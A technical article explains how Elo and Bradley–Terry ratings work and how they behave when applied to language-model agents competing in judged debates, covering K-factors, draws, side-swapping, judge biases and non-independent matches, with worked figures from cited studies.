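# Elo ratings for language-model agents, and what happens when matches are not independent

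## How an Elo rating is computed and what it claims

An Elo rating represents a competitor's strength in contests between two sides. It rises after a better result than the ratings predicted and falls after a worse one, and the gap between two competitors' ratings gives a forecast for their next match. Chess players have used such ratings since 1960. AI researchers now use them to rank language-model agents, each consisting of a language model and its prompt, tools, memory and sampling settings. The contests are often simulated debates in which models write speeches for two sides and a judge, usually another model, picks the winner. The arithmetic is the same as in chess, but chess players and language models meet its assumptions to different degrees.

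The Elo system is a form of paired comparison, which measures things by comparing them two at a time. Chess needs such a method because a game yields only a win, a draw or a loss, and a player's tournament total depends on who else entered. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, took up the problem in 1959 as chairman of a US Chess Federation committee. The federation adopted his system in 1960, and the World Chess Federation, FIDE, followed in 1970. Elo's *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978) describes the system as a way to convert a rating difference into a probability of scoring, and a percentage score back into a rating difference.

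### The two formulas

Suppose competitor A has rating $R_A$ and competitor B has rating $R_B$. A's expected score is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

and B's is $1 - E_A$. Where every match ends in a win or a loss, the expected score is simply the probability of winning. Draws count as half a win, so with draws in play an expected score of 0.75 could mean three wins in every four matches, or wins in half of them and draws in the rest. The base of 10 and the scale of 400 are conventions that set the size of a point.

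| Rating lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 |

Adding rating leads together multiplies their odds. A 200-point lead gives odds of about 3.16 to 1, so a 400-point lead gives odds of 3.16 times 3.16, or about 10 to 1. The expected score grows less evenly. The first 200 points of lead raise it by 26 percentage points, and the next 200 by only 15.

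After the match comes the update:

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $R_A'$ is A's new rating and $S_A$ is A's actual score: 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The K-factor, $K$, sets how far one result can move a rating. Arpad Elo put the practical range of $K$ at 10 to 32.

If A is rated 1500 and B is rated 1600, with $K = 32$, A's expected score is $1/(1 + 10^{0.25})$, or about 0.36. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20.5 points, and B loses the same amount. Their new ratings are 1520.5 and 1579.5, so the gap shrinks from 100 points to 59, and A's expected score in a rematch rises to 0.42. If A loses, its rating drops by only 11.5 points, because its expected score was already low. If they draw, A gains 4.5 points.

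Elo first assumed that a player's performances follow a normal distribution around an average, which leads to a slightly different table of expected scores. He worked out the logistic version above as an alternative. The choice matters little in the middle of the range. For a 400-point lead, the normal table gives 0.92 and the logistic one 0.91.

In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg tested how well the formula fits about 2.1 million games between players rated 2000 or more. White, who moves first, scored 0.04 more per game than predicted, an advantage worth about 35 rating points that the formula leaves out. Human underdogs also did slightly better than their ratings implied, while in nearly 100,000 games between chess programs, underdogs did worse. These errors are modest, and the formula fits chess fairly well. But the direction of the error changed with the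 kind of player, so a good fit in chess does not guarantee a good fit for debating agents.

### The Bradley–Terry model, fitted two ways

The model under the expected-score formula is older than Elo's system. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, recount. It gives each competitor $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and makes the log-odds of a win equal to the difference in strengths:

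$$\ln \frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{1 - P(i \text{ beats } j)} = \theta_i - \theta_j$$

An Elo rating is this strength on a different scale. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a benchmark that compares models by the things they build, uses the conversion $R_i = 1000 + (400/\ln 10)\,\theta_i$, so one unit of strength equals about 174 rating points.

Elo's update estimates these strengths one match at a time. Before a match, the model assigns a probability to each result. Afterwards, the update moves A's strength in the direction that would have made the observed result more probable. For a match without draws, the logarithm of the probability is $S_A \ln E_A + (1 - S_A)\ln(1 - E_A)$, and its slope with respect to A's strength is $S_A - E_A$. The Elo update takes a step up this slope, with $K$ setting the step size, and moves B's strength by the same amount in the opposite direction. In statistics, this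 is called stochastic gradient descent. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) contains the full derivation, and *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) proves that, when the Bradley–Terry model is true, Elo estimates the strengths at a rate competitive with the best known methods.

An online update like this uses each result once and then discards it. A batch fit keeps every result and finds the strengths that make the whole record most probable. In practice this is a logistic regression with one row per match, as in *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing models on questions about scientific literature. Match order doesn't affect a batch fit, and there is no K-factor to choose in advance, a point *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) makes about the method in general. At the best fit, the slope of the likelihood with respect to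 each rating is zero, which means each competitor's expected points equal its actual points. An agent with 14 points from 20 matches gets the rating at which the formula expects 14 points against those 20 opponents.

The batch fit dates back at least to Elo himself, who worked a version by hand, the "method of successive approximations", whenever he had a full record of games. One of his examples uses 342 games among nine masters of the mid-nineteenth century. Everyone starts at 500, and each pass recalculates a player's rating from his percentage score and the latest ratings of his opponents. Paul Morphy, the strongest of the nine, is rated 671 after the first pass and 695 after the fifth, when the ratings are starting to settle. FIDE's first international list came from the same procedure. The one-match-at-a-time update was for the daily running of a federation, where players improve and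 decline and recomputing every rating after each weekend would be tedious.

In a batch fit, a competitor that wins every match has no finite best-fitting rating, because a higher rating always makes the record a little more probable. Elo noted this problem for perfect scores. One remedy is to add a prior that pulls ratings mildly towards the middle. *ArtifactArena* treats each rating, before any match, as a draw from a bell curve centred on 1000 with a standard deviation of 800.

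The team behind the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, now called Arena, notes that the online Elo score never converges, which is both its benefit and its drawback, while the batch score converges on the true strengths if there are any. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) shows that even when the model is false, online Elo's forecasts are still right on average for every competitor that plays often enough. This holds even if an adversary picks the matches and results, as long as the ratings stay bounded.

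Forecasts can meet that guarantee and still be wrong for individual pairs of agents. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) points out that when three agents beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, all three get the same rating and every forecast is one half. If each agent meets the other two equally often, those forecasts are right on average for all three, even though they are wrong for every pair.

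### Only differences carry meaning

Both formulas depend only on the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating changes no forecast. The level of the scale is therefore arbitrary. Elo set a strong club player at around 2000 because chess players were used to that number, and said that other numbers would have worked as well.

Ratings from separate pools cannot be compared. If ten weak agents play one tournament and ten strong agents play another, each with its average set at 1000, both winners might be rated 1150. Raising everyone in the second tournament by 300 points would fit its results exactly as well, so we cannot tell from the results how far apart the winners are. We can only find out from matches that link the pools. More generally, Fang and colleagues state that a single ranking requires a chain of matches between any two competitors. These matches must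 also be the same kind of contest, because an agent that debates before one judge in the first tournament and a very different judge in the second may not have the same strength in both.

The size of a point also needs checking, because it depends on how the ratings were scaled. Arena describes multiplying its fitted strengths by 400 and adding 1000, and calls the step cosmetic, which is true for the forecasts. But the strengths in that description are in natural logarithms, so, taken literally, a 400-point lead would mean odds of about 2.7 to 1 (an expected score of 0.73) instead of the usual 10 to 1.

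### What the rating takes for granted

To read a rating as a measure of strength, and to trust the error bars around it, one has to accept five things.

1. Each competitor has one strength, and it applies against every opponent, on every topic and from either side. White's 35 points in chess are a small and well-measured breach.
2. Strengths do not change while the matches are going on. A batch fit needs this outright. Online Elo can follow a slow drift, at the price of never settling.
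3. Strengths add up. If A is a 3.16 to 1 favourite over B, and B over C, then A must be a 10 to 1 favourite over C. This property, additivity, is a strong demand, and people who use the scale have doubted it from early on. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warned that two score gaps of 2, each accurate on its own, would probably combine to less than 4.
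4. Results are conditionally independent: once the strengths are given, the result of one match tells nothing more about the result of another. Two debates on a topic that happens to suit one agent can break this.
5. The choice of who meets whom does not distort the estimate. Fang and colleagues note that the standard analysis quietly supposes pairings to be unrelated to strength. A tournament that keeps matching leaders with leaders is already outside that description.

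The Elo computation returns a rating whether or not these assumptions hold, so evidence that they hold has to come from how the matches were set up and from checks on the results.

### From chess to language models

Language-model researchers adopted the Elo scale because many of the things they want from a model, such as a helpful answer, have no answer key, but people and other models can readily say which of two answers they prefer. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used an Elo scale to compare assistants with each other and with human writers. The scale became widely known through LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a public site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Later, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) reported ratings for models that argue before a judge. In *Accelerating scientific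 discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) rated scientific hypotheses that a Google system generates and compares in a tournament.

Language models with frozen weights suit the Elo model better than chess players do in one respect, because their ability does not change with fatigue, study or age. LMSYS gave this stability as one of two reasons for moving Chatbot Arena from online Elo to a Bradley–Terry batch fit. The other was that it held the complete record of matches, which included more than 130,000 votes by December 2023.

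LMSYS acknowledged a limit to this reason, which is that a company can change a model it hosts without telling anyone. LMSYS had been pooling the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March and June 2023. When it rated them separately, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. That 49-point gap gives the March version an expected score of 0.57 against the June version. Some of the gap may have come from changes in the visitors or the opponents rather than in GPT-4, so LMSYS brought the March version back to collect new votes.

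Language models are steadier competitors than chess players, but their matches can be less independent. Chess games also start from the same position, but the players make their own game from there and no third party decides who won. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) rated twelve kinds of answer, some deliberately flawed, by comparing every pair on the same 40 questions in both orders of presentation. That makes 5,280 comparisons, but each question appears in 132 of them. GPT-4 judged the full set, so its preference for longer answers was present in every match.

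## Turning simulated debates into ratings

Elo's formulas need two competitors and a score between 0 and 1, both of which a chess game provides. A simulated debate produces only a transcript, so whoever runs the tournament has to decide what the competitors are, what counts as a win and how many matches each transcript counts as. These choices can change the ratings even when the speeches are the same.

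### From a topic to a rating change

*Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban, 2024) ranks nine models by having them debate each other and counting their wins. It does not compute ratings, but only one more step would be needed to produce them.

1. Fix the topic and the sides. They used 25 open questions, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels. One model takes one side and speaks first, and the other takes the opposite side.
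2. Generate the speeches. Each model receives the debate so far, with instructions to back its side with logic, facts and evidence. A debate has four rounds.
3. Obtain a verdict. GPT-4 reads the whole transcript, weighs such things as clarity, evidence and rebuttals, and names a winner.
4. Turn the verdict into a score. The two models debate each topic twice, swapping roles. A model must win both debates to take the topic, and otherwise the topic is a draw.
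5. Update both ratings. The score goes into Elo's formula, or joins the record for a batch fit.

What the rating measures depends on the order of speeches and the question put to the judge. Moniri and colleagues let the second speaker see the first speaker's argument before replying. In a simultaneous debate, both sides write each round without seeing the other's speech for that round. Moniri and colleagues asked GPT-4 which model debated better, whereas Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked their judge which stance was right. An agent that argues better can still lose on the second question if the judge favoured the other stance from the start.

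### Scores between a loss and a win

A judge model also assigns a probability to each possible verdict, which indicates its confidence. Elo's update can use the probability of a verdict for A as the score $S_A$, instead of a 1 or a 0. Suppose A, rated 1200, debates B, rated 1300, with $K = 32$, so that A's expected score is 0.36. If the judge assigns 60% probability to a verdict for A, a win-or-loss rule counts the match as a win and gives A 20.5 points. Using the probability as the score gives A 32 × (0.60 − 0.36), or about 7.7 points.

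Scoring debates by the judge's probabilities keeps information that a win-or-loss verdict discards, but it also makes the ratings depend on the judge's confidence. If a judge prefers A to B in every debate, win-or-loss scoring gives A a perfect record and no finite rating. A batch fit to the probabilities puts A 70 points ahead if the judge is 60% sure each time and 512 points ahead if it is 95% sure, even though the verdicts are the same. The judge's confidence in one verdict also differs from the share of debates that A would win, which is what an expected score is supposed to forecast.

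*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) works out when this affects the ranking. If all of a judge's probabilities fit a single set of strengths, making the probabilities uniformly more extreme only stretches the ratings, and win-or-loss scoring gives the same order. But real judges contradict themselves, for example by preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The ratings are then a compromise between probabilities that cannot all be right, and win-or-loss scoring can work better because it ignores their sizes. Qian and colleagues found that, with single judges, win-or-loss scoring beat probabilities for some of the text qualities being judged. For panels of judges, they estimated a number for each judge that reduces the influence of the noisy ones, and this beat plain averaging.

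Fractional scores can come from graded verdicts as well as from probabilities. *Before the Action* (2026), which compares sets of research hypotheses, asks the judge for one of five verdicts and scores them 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The choice of values affects the ratings. In a plain Bradley–Terry fit, an agent judged "better" than its opponent in every match, but never "significantly better", ends up 191 points ahead because that verdict is worth 0.75. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) asks the judge three times about each pair of arguments and keeps the majority verdict, or records a tie if there is no majority. This makes the verdict more stable but hides how close the vote was, since 2–1 and 3–0 both count as a win.

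### Swapping sides and speaking order

One side of a topic is often easier to defend, and judges may favour whoever speaks first or last. Organisers therefore repeat a debate after swapping the agents' sides, their speaking order, or the order in which the judge reads their speeches.

Moniri and colleagues swap the side and the speaking order together, so the first speaker always defends the same side. When they set each model against itself, about nine in ten topics ended as draws. Two copies of a model are equally strong, so if each debate were a coin toss, only about half the topics would be draws. The side or the speaking order apparently decided nearly all of these debates, but we can't tell which from this design.

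A judge can read the speeches of a simultaneous debate in either order, but not those of a sequential debate, because the second speaker answers the first. Carro and colleagues ran both formats, and in the sequential one they could only change which debater spoke first. The second speaker won far more than half of the 290 debates in five of their six pairings.

Swapping positions gives both agents an equal share of a position's advantage, but the advantage still affects each verdict. *PsychePass* (2026), a tournament for models acting as therapists, swapped positions and still found verdicts split 56.8 to 37.5 by position. Showing the judge the two records in alternating slices narrowed the split to 47.4 to 46.0.

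A bias of this kind shrinks rating gaps even when each agent speaks first and second equally often. Suppose A's true lead over B is 200 points, and speaking second adds 200 points. A's expected score is 0.91 when it speaks second and 0.50 when it speaks first. The average is 0.705, which corresponds to a lead of only 151 points. If speaking second adds 400 points, A's measured lead falls to 74. A batch fit can avoid this by estimating the advantage of position separately, like White's 35 points in chess, but only if the record lists the results for each speaking order separately.

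### One match or two

Suppose A (1200) and B (1300) debate a topic twice, swapping sides, and each wins once. With $K = 32$, A's rating gain depends on how the organiser enters the results.

| How the pair enters the record | A's gain |
|---|---|
| One drawn match | 4.5 |
| Two matches, win first | 7.2 |
| Two matches, loss first | 9.9 |
| Two matches, both scored against the starting ratings | 9.0 |

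If the results are recorded as one drawn match, A gains 32 × (0.5 − 0.36), or about 4.5 points. If they are recorded as a win and then a loss, A gains 20.5 points, which narrows the gap to 59, and then loses 13.3, for a net gain of 7.2. If the loss comes first, A drops 11.5 points, which widens the gap to 123, and then gains 21.4 from the win, for a net gain of 9.9. Scoring both matches against the starting ratings removes the effect of order and gives A exactly twice the gain from the draw. An organiser who wants two entries without doubling the gain can halve $K$.

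*Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* explains the factor of two. Elo's system doesn't specify the probability of a draw, but scoring a draw as half a win amounts to treating each match as two hidden, independent win-or-loss games. If $E$ is the chance of winning one game, a competitor wins the match with probability $E^2$ and draws it with probability $2E(1-E)$, so equal competitors should draw half their matches. A swapped pair does consist of two games, but identical models draw nine in ten pairs, which shows that the games are not independent.

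A batch fit gives the same ratings whether each pair enters as one averaged score or as two results, but entering two results narrows the error bars by a factor of about 1.4 because they count as twice as much evidence. Whether that is justified depends on what was swapped. If the debaters swapped sides and the side decides most debates, a debater's two results tend to offset each other. Their average then varies less than the average of two unrelated debates, so even the narrower error bars may be too wide. If the same speeches were judged twice, the second reading usually adds little information, and counting it as a new match makes the rating look more certain than it is.

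If the judge gives probabilities, we also have to decide how to convert them into a score. Suppose the judge puts 70% on A when it reads A's speeches first, and 60% on B when it reads B's first. If we count only which side the judge favors, each side wins once and A scores 0.5. Qian and colleagues instead average A's two probabilities, 0.7 and 0.4, which gives 0.55. Their win-or-loss version then counts 0.55 as a full win, a score of 1. With the ratings above, A would gain 4.5, 6.1 or 20.5 points, respectively.

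### When the judge sees no difference

Draws also arise when a judge finds the two sides equally good. Elo's update then moves the two ratings closer together, which makes sense if a draw is a sign of equal strength. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubt this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. They replayed about 160,000 human votes on pairs of model answers, of which 30–40% were draws, and predicted each result from the ratings so far. Skipping the update after draws improved Elo's prediction accuracy by a relative 3.0%, even though the test still included draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random didn't help. Draws were about 37% more likely on the easiest questions, while closeness in rating hardly predicted them.

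There is good reason to distrust draws in chat votes, but dropping split pairs, which count as draws, from a debate tournament can badly distort the ratings. In Moniri and colleagues' results, Llama-2-70b beat Llama-2-7b on nine topics, lost none and drew 16. If draws count as half a win, it scores 0.68 and leads by 131 points. Without the draws, its record is 9–0 and it has no finite rating. The choice hardly matters in very large records. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) fitted nearly 1.8 million votes with ties as half wins, and the ratings correlated at 0.999 with ratings fitted to decisive votes alone.

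Half-point draws can also stop being informative as competitors improve. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) describes this in correspondence chess, where the strongest players draw almost every game. Those draws added little information to the sport's Elo-based ratings, and its federation commissioned a replacement. Debates could also end mostly in draws if strong agents always win from the easier side. One remedy is to model draws explicitly, as *Before the Action* does with an extra parameter for how common they are.

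### What carries the rating

The rated unit is whatever the organiser enters as one competitor, and it need not be the agent that speaks. In *Tournament of Prompts* (2025), two agents debate which of two outputs is better, each instructed to stay loyal to its side, and the ratings belong to the prompts that produced the outputs. Google's Co-Scientist likewise rates hypotheses. In such tournaments, an agent that argues well can raise the rating of a weak entry.

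One agent can also be treated as several competitors. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) rate each agent separately at each token budget, meaning the amount of text it has processed. They gave four coding agents 14 open-ended problems, with five sessions per problem and a target of 100 million tokens per session. A program scores the solutions, with no debate or model judge. The better solution wins, and equal scores count as half a win each. When they rate an agent against itself, they leave out matches between two budgets of the same session, because the best solution so far can't get worse and the larger budget could never lose.

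These ratings come with a useful yardstick. Suppose one entrant makes $n$ independent attempts at a problem and keeps the best, while another makes $m$. If there are no ties, the best of all $n + m$ attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the first entrant holds it with probability $n/(n+m)$. The odds are $n$ to $m$, which corresponds to a rating difference of

$$400 \log_{10}(n/m)$$

Making ten times as many attempts therefore adds 400 points, whatever the problem. Several of the agents at first gained more than this from a tenfold increase in tokens, because they could build on their earlier work. In the pooled results, all four gained less than this at the largest budgets. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions scored 264 points higher than using them all in one. On tasks like these, reporting a model's rating without its token budget leaves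 out a difference of hundreds of points.

### Arguing for and against one's own beliefs

Carro and colleagues gave each model separate ratings depending on what it was arguing. They collected 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, asked four models each question five times, and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then rephrased the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. The four models debated each other on these questions, with three turns of about 200 words per side and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge. The debates used sequential and simultaneous formats from earlier experiments by Akbir Khan, Zachary Kenton and their colleagues.

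In the simultaneous format, each pair of models argued both sides of every question, and the judge read the speeches in both orders. Averaging the verdicts gave each question a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Carro and colleagues then chose the ratings that minimized the squared error between expected and actual scores. OpenAI's o3 was rated +110.7, Claude Sonnet 4 +12.9, GPT-4o −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash −88.3. The expected scores are close to the win rates the paper reports for each pair.

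| Pair | Rating lead | Expected score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 over Gemini 2.0 Flash | 199 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| o3 over GPT-4o | 146 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 over Gemini 2.0 Flash | 101 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| o3 over Claude Sonnet 4 | 98 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o over Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 over GPT-4o | 48 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

A single rating per model describes this small group well, at least within one format. The order changed in sequential debates, where GPT-4o (−59.8) dropped just below Gemini 2.0 Flash (−53.8).

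Next, Carro and colleagues treated each model as two competitors, one arguing for its own belief and one arguing against it, and fitted the ratings again. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their beliefs. In sequential debates, the gap was fairly small for o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash and large for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 nearly matched o3 when both argued for their beliefs, but fell behind overall because it did badly when arguing against them.

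Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge's own views may explain much of it. In the simultaneous format, the judge ruled 24 times on each question, and on average 84.5% of those rulings favoured the same stance, whoever defended it. Carro and colleagues also conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. If the judge tends to share the debaters' beliefs, a model arguing for its own belief usually has the side the judge already prefers, so it could win more often without arguing better. This explanation fits another of their results, in which GPT-5-chat compared arguments by the same model and found the ones against the model's beliefs clearer, more relevant and better supported.

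### Agent4Debate: two judges, two sets of ratings

In an early debate tournament, reported in *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) rated the competitors twice, once from human judges' verdicts and once from an automatic judge's. They were testing Agent4Debate, a 2024 system in which four model-driven roles search for material, plan, write and review the speeches. The competitors were Agent4Debate running on seven different models, two simpler baselines, and ten experienced human debaters who shared a single rating. They held 200 debates on 66 Chinese motions. Three human judges ruled on every debate, and Debatrix, an automatic judge running on GPT-4o-mini, assessed each one three times. Zhang and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each set of verdicts, giving 3–0 results a weight of 0.95 and 2–1 results a weight of 0.73.

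Agent4Debate running on Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked first with both the human judges and Debatrix. The human debaters ranked fourth of ten with the human judges, with a rating of 1006, and ninth with Debatrix, with a rating of 978. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Debatrix gave the human debaters lower scores partly because it used machine transcripts of their speeches, which had few citations and a lot of informal language. In 30 debates against Agent4Debate, the human debaters averaged 1.22 points out of 3 from the human judges and 0.42 from Debatrix.

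That last figure is hard to reconcile with the ratings. A share of 0.42 out of 3 is 14%, which would put the humans about 315 points behind their opponents on the usual scale. Their Debatrix rating is only 42 points below the average of the seven Agent4Debate versions, so the ratings don't seem to use that scale. The ten debaters also share one rating, which hides any differences among them. *This House Debates AI* (2026) ranked debaters individually, with five raters per debate. Its language model won 51.2% of the time and came sixth of 21.

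The error bars are wide and, for some competitors, very lopsided. With Debatrix, the 95% interval for the humans runs from 550 points below their rating to 64 above it. The weaker baseline has a similar interval with both judges. A likely cause is that these competitors won few debates. Such intervals usually come from refitting the ratings to random resamples of the matches, and a competitor's best-fitting rating has no lower limit in a resample where it has no wins.

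Zhang and colleagues estimated that a newcomer's rank becomes relatively stable after about 15 debates. This is optimistic, because if a newcomer splits 15 independent debates evenly against opponents of known strength, the 95% interval for its expected score runs from about 0.25 to 0.75, or roughly 190 points either way on the usual Elo scale. Fifteen debates are enough to distinguish an agent that nearly always wins from one that nearly always loses, but not to rank close competitors. Even with an average of about 40 debates per competitor in this tournament, the intervals of all seven Agent4Debate versions overlapped when Debatrix was the judge.

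## Starting ratings and the K-factor

Online Elo requires a starting rating for each agent and a value of $K$ before the first match, while a batch fit requires neither. The starting rating hardly matters unless new agents join later, but the K-factor always matters because it determines how quickly the effect of a bad start fades and how much chance results affect the ratings afterwards.

### Where everyone starts

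If all agents start with the same rating, its value is arbitrary because the Elo formulas use only rating differences. Starting everyone at 1500 instead of 1000 makes every later rating exactly 500 points higher.

Unequal starting ratings affect later ratings, but the effect fades. Cortez and Tossounian (2024), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, compare two runs that have the same matches and results and differ only in their starting ratings, which have the same average. They prove that no match increases the overall distance between the two lists of ratings, and that with random pairings the distance shrinks to zero. An agent with an inflated rating also has an inflated expected score, so it gains less from a win and loses more from a defeat. The effect can take many matches to fade, because each match moves a rating by less than $K$ points. At $K = 32$,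 an agent that starts 800 points too low needs more than 25 matches to recover, even if it wins them all.

The starting rating begins to matter when a newcomer joins a pool whose ratings have already spread out. Suppose ten agents average 1000 and an eleventh enters at 1000, as if it were an average member, but is really 200 points stronger than the average. Elo only moves points between agents, so the newcomer's gains come from the other ten. The average of all eleven stays at 1000, and the ratings settle with the newcomer near 1182 and the others averaging 982. The ten have each lost about 18 points without debating any worse, and an organiser comparing this month's ratings with last month's could mistake the loss for a decline in performance.

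Equal starting ratings also set every gap to zero, so when agents differ in strength, their early ratings tend to be too close together. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, checks for this by finding the factor by which the rating gaps should be multiplied to predict results best. If the factor is above one, the ratings haven't finished spreading out. He applied this check to six years of FIFA's men's football ranking and found that the ratings of the vast majority of national teams had not converged.

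### How fast a wrong gap closes

Suppose two nearly equal agents play each other repeatedly. Let $D$ be the first agent's rating minus the second's, and $\delta$ the same difference in their true strengths. One agent gains the points the other loses, so a match changes $D$ by $2K(S - E(D))$, where $S$ is the first agent's score and $E(D)$ is its expected score at gap $D$. The average score is $E(\delta)$, so the average change in $D$ is $2K(E(\delta) - E(D))$.

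Near zero, the expected-score curve is almost a straight line with a slope of $\ln 10/1600$, or about 0.00144 per point. If $e = D - \delta$ is the error in the gap, then on average

$$e_{\text{next}} \approx (1 - 0.0029K)\,e$$

At $K = 32$, each match removes about 9% of the remaining error in the rating gap, so about 38% of the starting error is left after 10 matches and 5.5% after 30. At $K = 4$, each match removes only 1.2%, and 71% is left after 30 matches.

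A newcomer that meets a different opponent each time corrects its rating at half this speed. Its own rating changes as before, but the matching changes to its opponents' ratings are spread over many agents. Szczecinski gives a time constant of $4s/K$ matches, where $s = 400/\ln 10 \approx 174$, for the error to fall to 37% of its starting size. That is about 22 matches at $K = 32$ and 174 at $K = 4$. He suggests waiting two or three time constants, or 43 to 65 matches at $K = 32$.

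The newcomer that entered 200 points too low would still be about 130 points too low after 10 matches against opponents of its own strength, and about 50 too low after 30. Few debate tournaments give each agent that many matches, so with online Elo the starting value can easily affect the published ranking.

### What speed costs

A large $K$ corrects errors quickly, but it also reacts strongly to luck. Suppose two agents are exactly equal and no match ends in a draw. Each result moves the gap up or down by $K$ points at random, on top of the pull towards the true gap. Writing $a = 0.0029K$ for the share of the error that a match removes, the variance $V$ of the gap settles where the pull and the noise balance:

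$$V = (1-a)^2 V + K^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{K^2}{a(2-a)}$$

At $K = 32$, the rating gap between two equal agents has a standard deviation of about 76 points. About a third of the time, one of them is rated at least 76 points above the other, which gives it an expected score of 0.61 or more. At $K = 4$, the standard deviation is 26 points.

| K | Wrong gap left after 10 matches | After 30 | Standard deviation of the gap | Equally precise batch fit |
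|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89% | 71% | 26 | 173 matches |
| 10 | 75% | 42% | 42 | 68 matches |
| 16 | 62% | 24% | 53 | 42 matches |
| 32 | 38% | 5.5% | 76 | 21 matches |

The last column gives the number of matches a batch fit would need to be as precise as the current gap. A batch fit to $n$ matches between equal agents has a standard error of about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, which is 76 at $n = 21$. Even after a pair has debated a thousand times, their latest gap at $K = 32$ is only as precise as a batch fit to 21 of those debates. Halving the noise requires dividing $K$ by four, which makes corrections about four times slower.

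These figures assume independent results. A run of debates on topics that suit one agent can push the gap further than luck would. Draws make the gap vary less. If half of the matches between equal agents are draws, the standard deviation at $K = 32$ falls from 76 to about 54.

The same trade-off appears in larger pools. Szczecinski gives each rating a variance of about $sK/2$, so the gap between two agents has a variance of about $sK$, close to the figure above. He tested the formula in 200 simulated tournaments with 30 players. For an average $K$ of 20, it predicted a standard deviation of 42 points per rating, which matched the simulations. For $K = 60$, it predicted 72 points, and the simulations gave 76.

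His rule of thumb is to call one player better only if the ratings differ by at least $\sqrt{Ks}$, which is 75 points at $K = 32$. At that gap, the probability that the higher-rated player really is stronger is about 84%, assuming all true gaps were equally likely beforehand. The probability is lower among agents known to be close in strength.

### Why the ratings never settle

With a constant $K$, the ratings form a Markov chain, meaning that the next ratings depend only on the current ratings, the pair that meets and the result, not on the earlier matches or how many there were. Even if two equal agents have exactly the right ratings, their next decisive match moves the gap between them by $K$ points, so the ratings cannot stay correct.

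The ratings keep changing, but their distribution, meaning how often they take each set of values in the long run, settles. Cortez and Tossounian prove that, when Bradley–Terry holds and pairings are random, there is exactly one such distribution, and the ratings approach it exponentially fast. Any list of ratings with the right average remains possible, because a long enough run of luck can move an agent's rating any distance, but very large deviations are extremely rare. They also prove that for small $K$ the average error is at most proportional to $\sqrt{K}$, which is consistent with the standard deviations above.

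*An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* shows that an agent's long-run average rating usually differs from its true strength, even though its long-run average forecast is correct over the opponents it actually meets. The average forecast is correct because, once the distribution of ratings has settled, an agent's rating has no average tendency to rise or fall. Each match changes the rating by $K(S - E)$, so the average of the forecast $E$ must equal the average of the score $S$.

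The bias comes from the shape of the expected-score curve, which is concave for positive leads. Suppose A is truly 200 points stronger than B, so that it should score 0.76. Because the curve flattens as the lead grows, overestimating the gap by 75 points raises the forecast by less than underestimating it by 75 points lowers it. For the forecasts to average 0.76, the estimated gap has to average a little more than 200. Simulations by Cortez and Tossounian confirm that leads come out too large. *An Analysis* argues informally that the curve bends the other way here, which would make leads too small, but this is incorrect for positive leads.

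The plot uses a $K$ equivalent to about 350 to make the effect visible. The effect is small at ordinary values of $K$. Approximating the Elo curve around the true gap gives a bias of about $K(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$ points, where $p$ is the stronger agent's true chance of winning. At $K = 32$, the bias adds about 8 points to a 200-point lead, and it is always below 16 points. Random fluctuation in the ratings is several times larger.

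Elo forecasts can be right on average even if nearly every individual forecast is wrong. For two equal agents at $K = 32$, the forecast for one of them might be 0.61 one week and 0.39 the next. These average to the correct 0.50, but anyone who trusts a large rating lead will be overconfident. Szczecinski therefore recommends shrinking rating gaps before using them for prediction. In his simulations, the best divisor was about 1.13 for an average $K$ of 20 and 1.45 for $K = 60$. The correction improved the forecasts only at the higher $K$.

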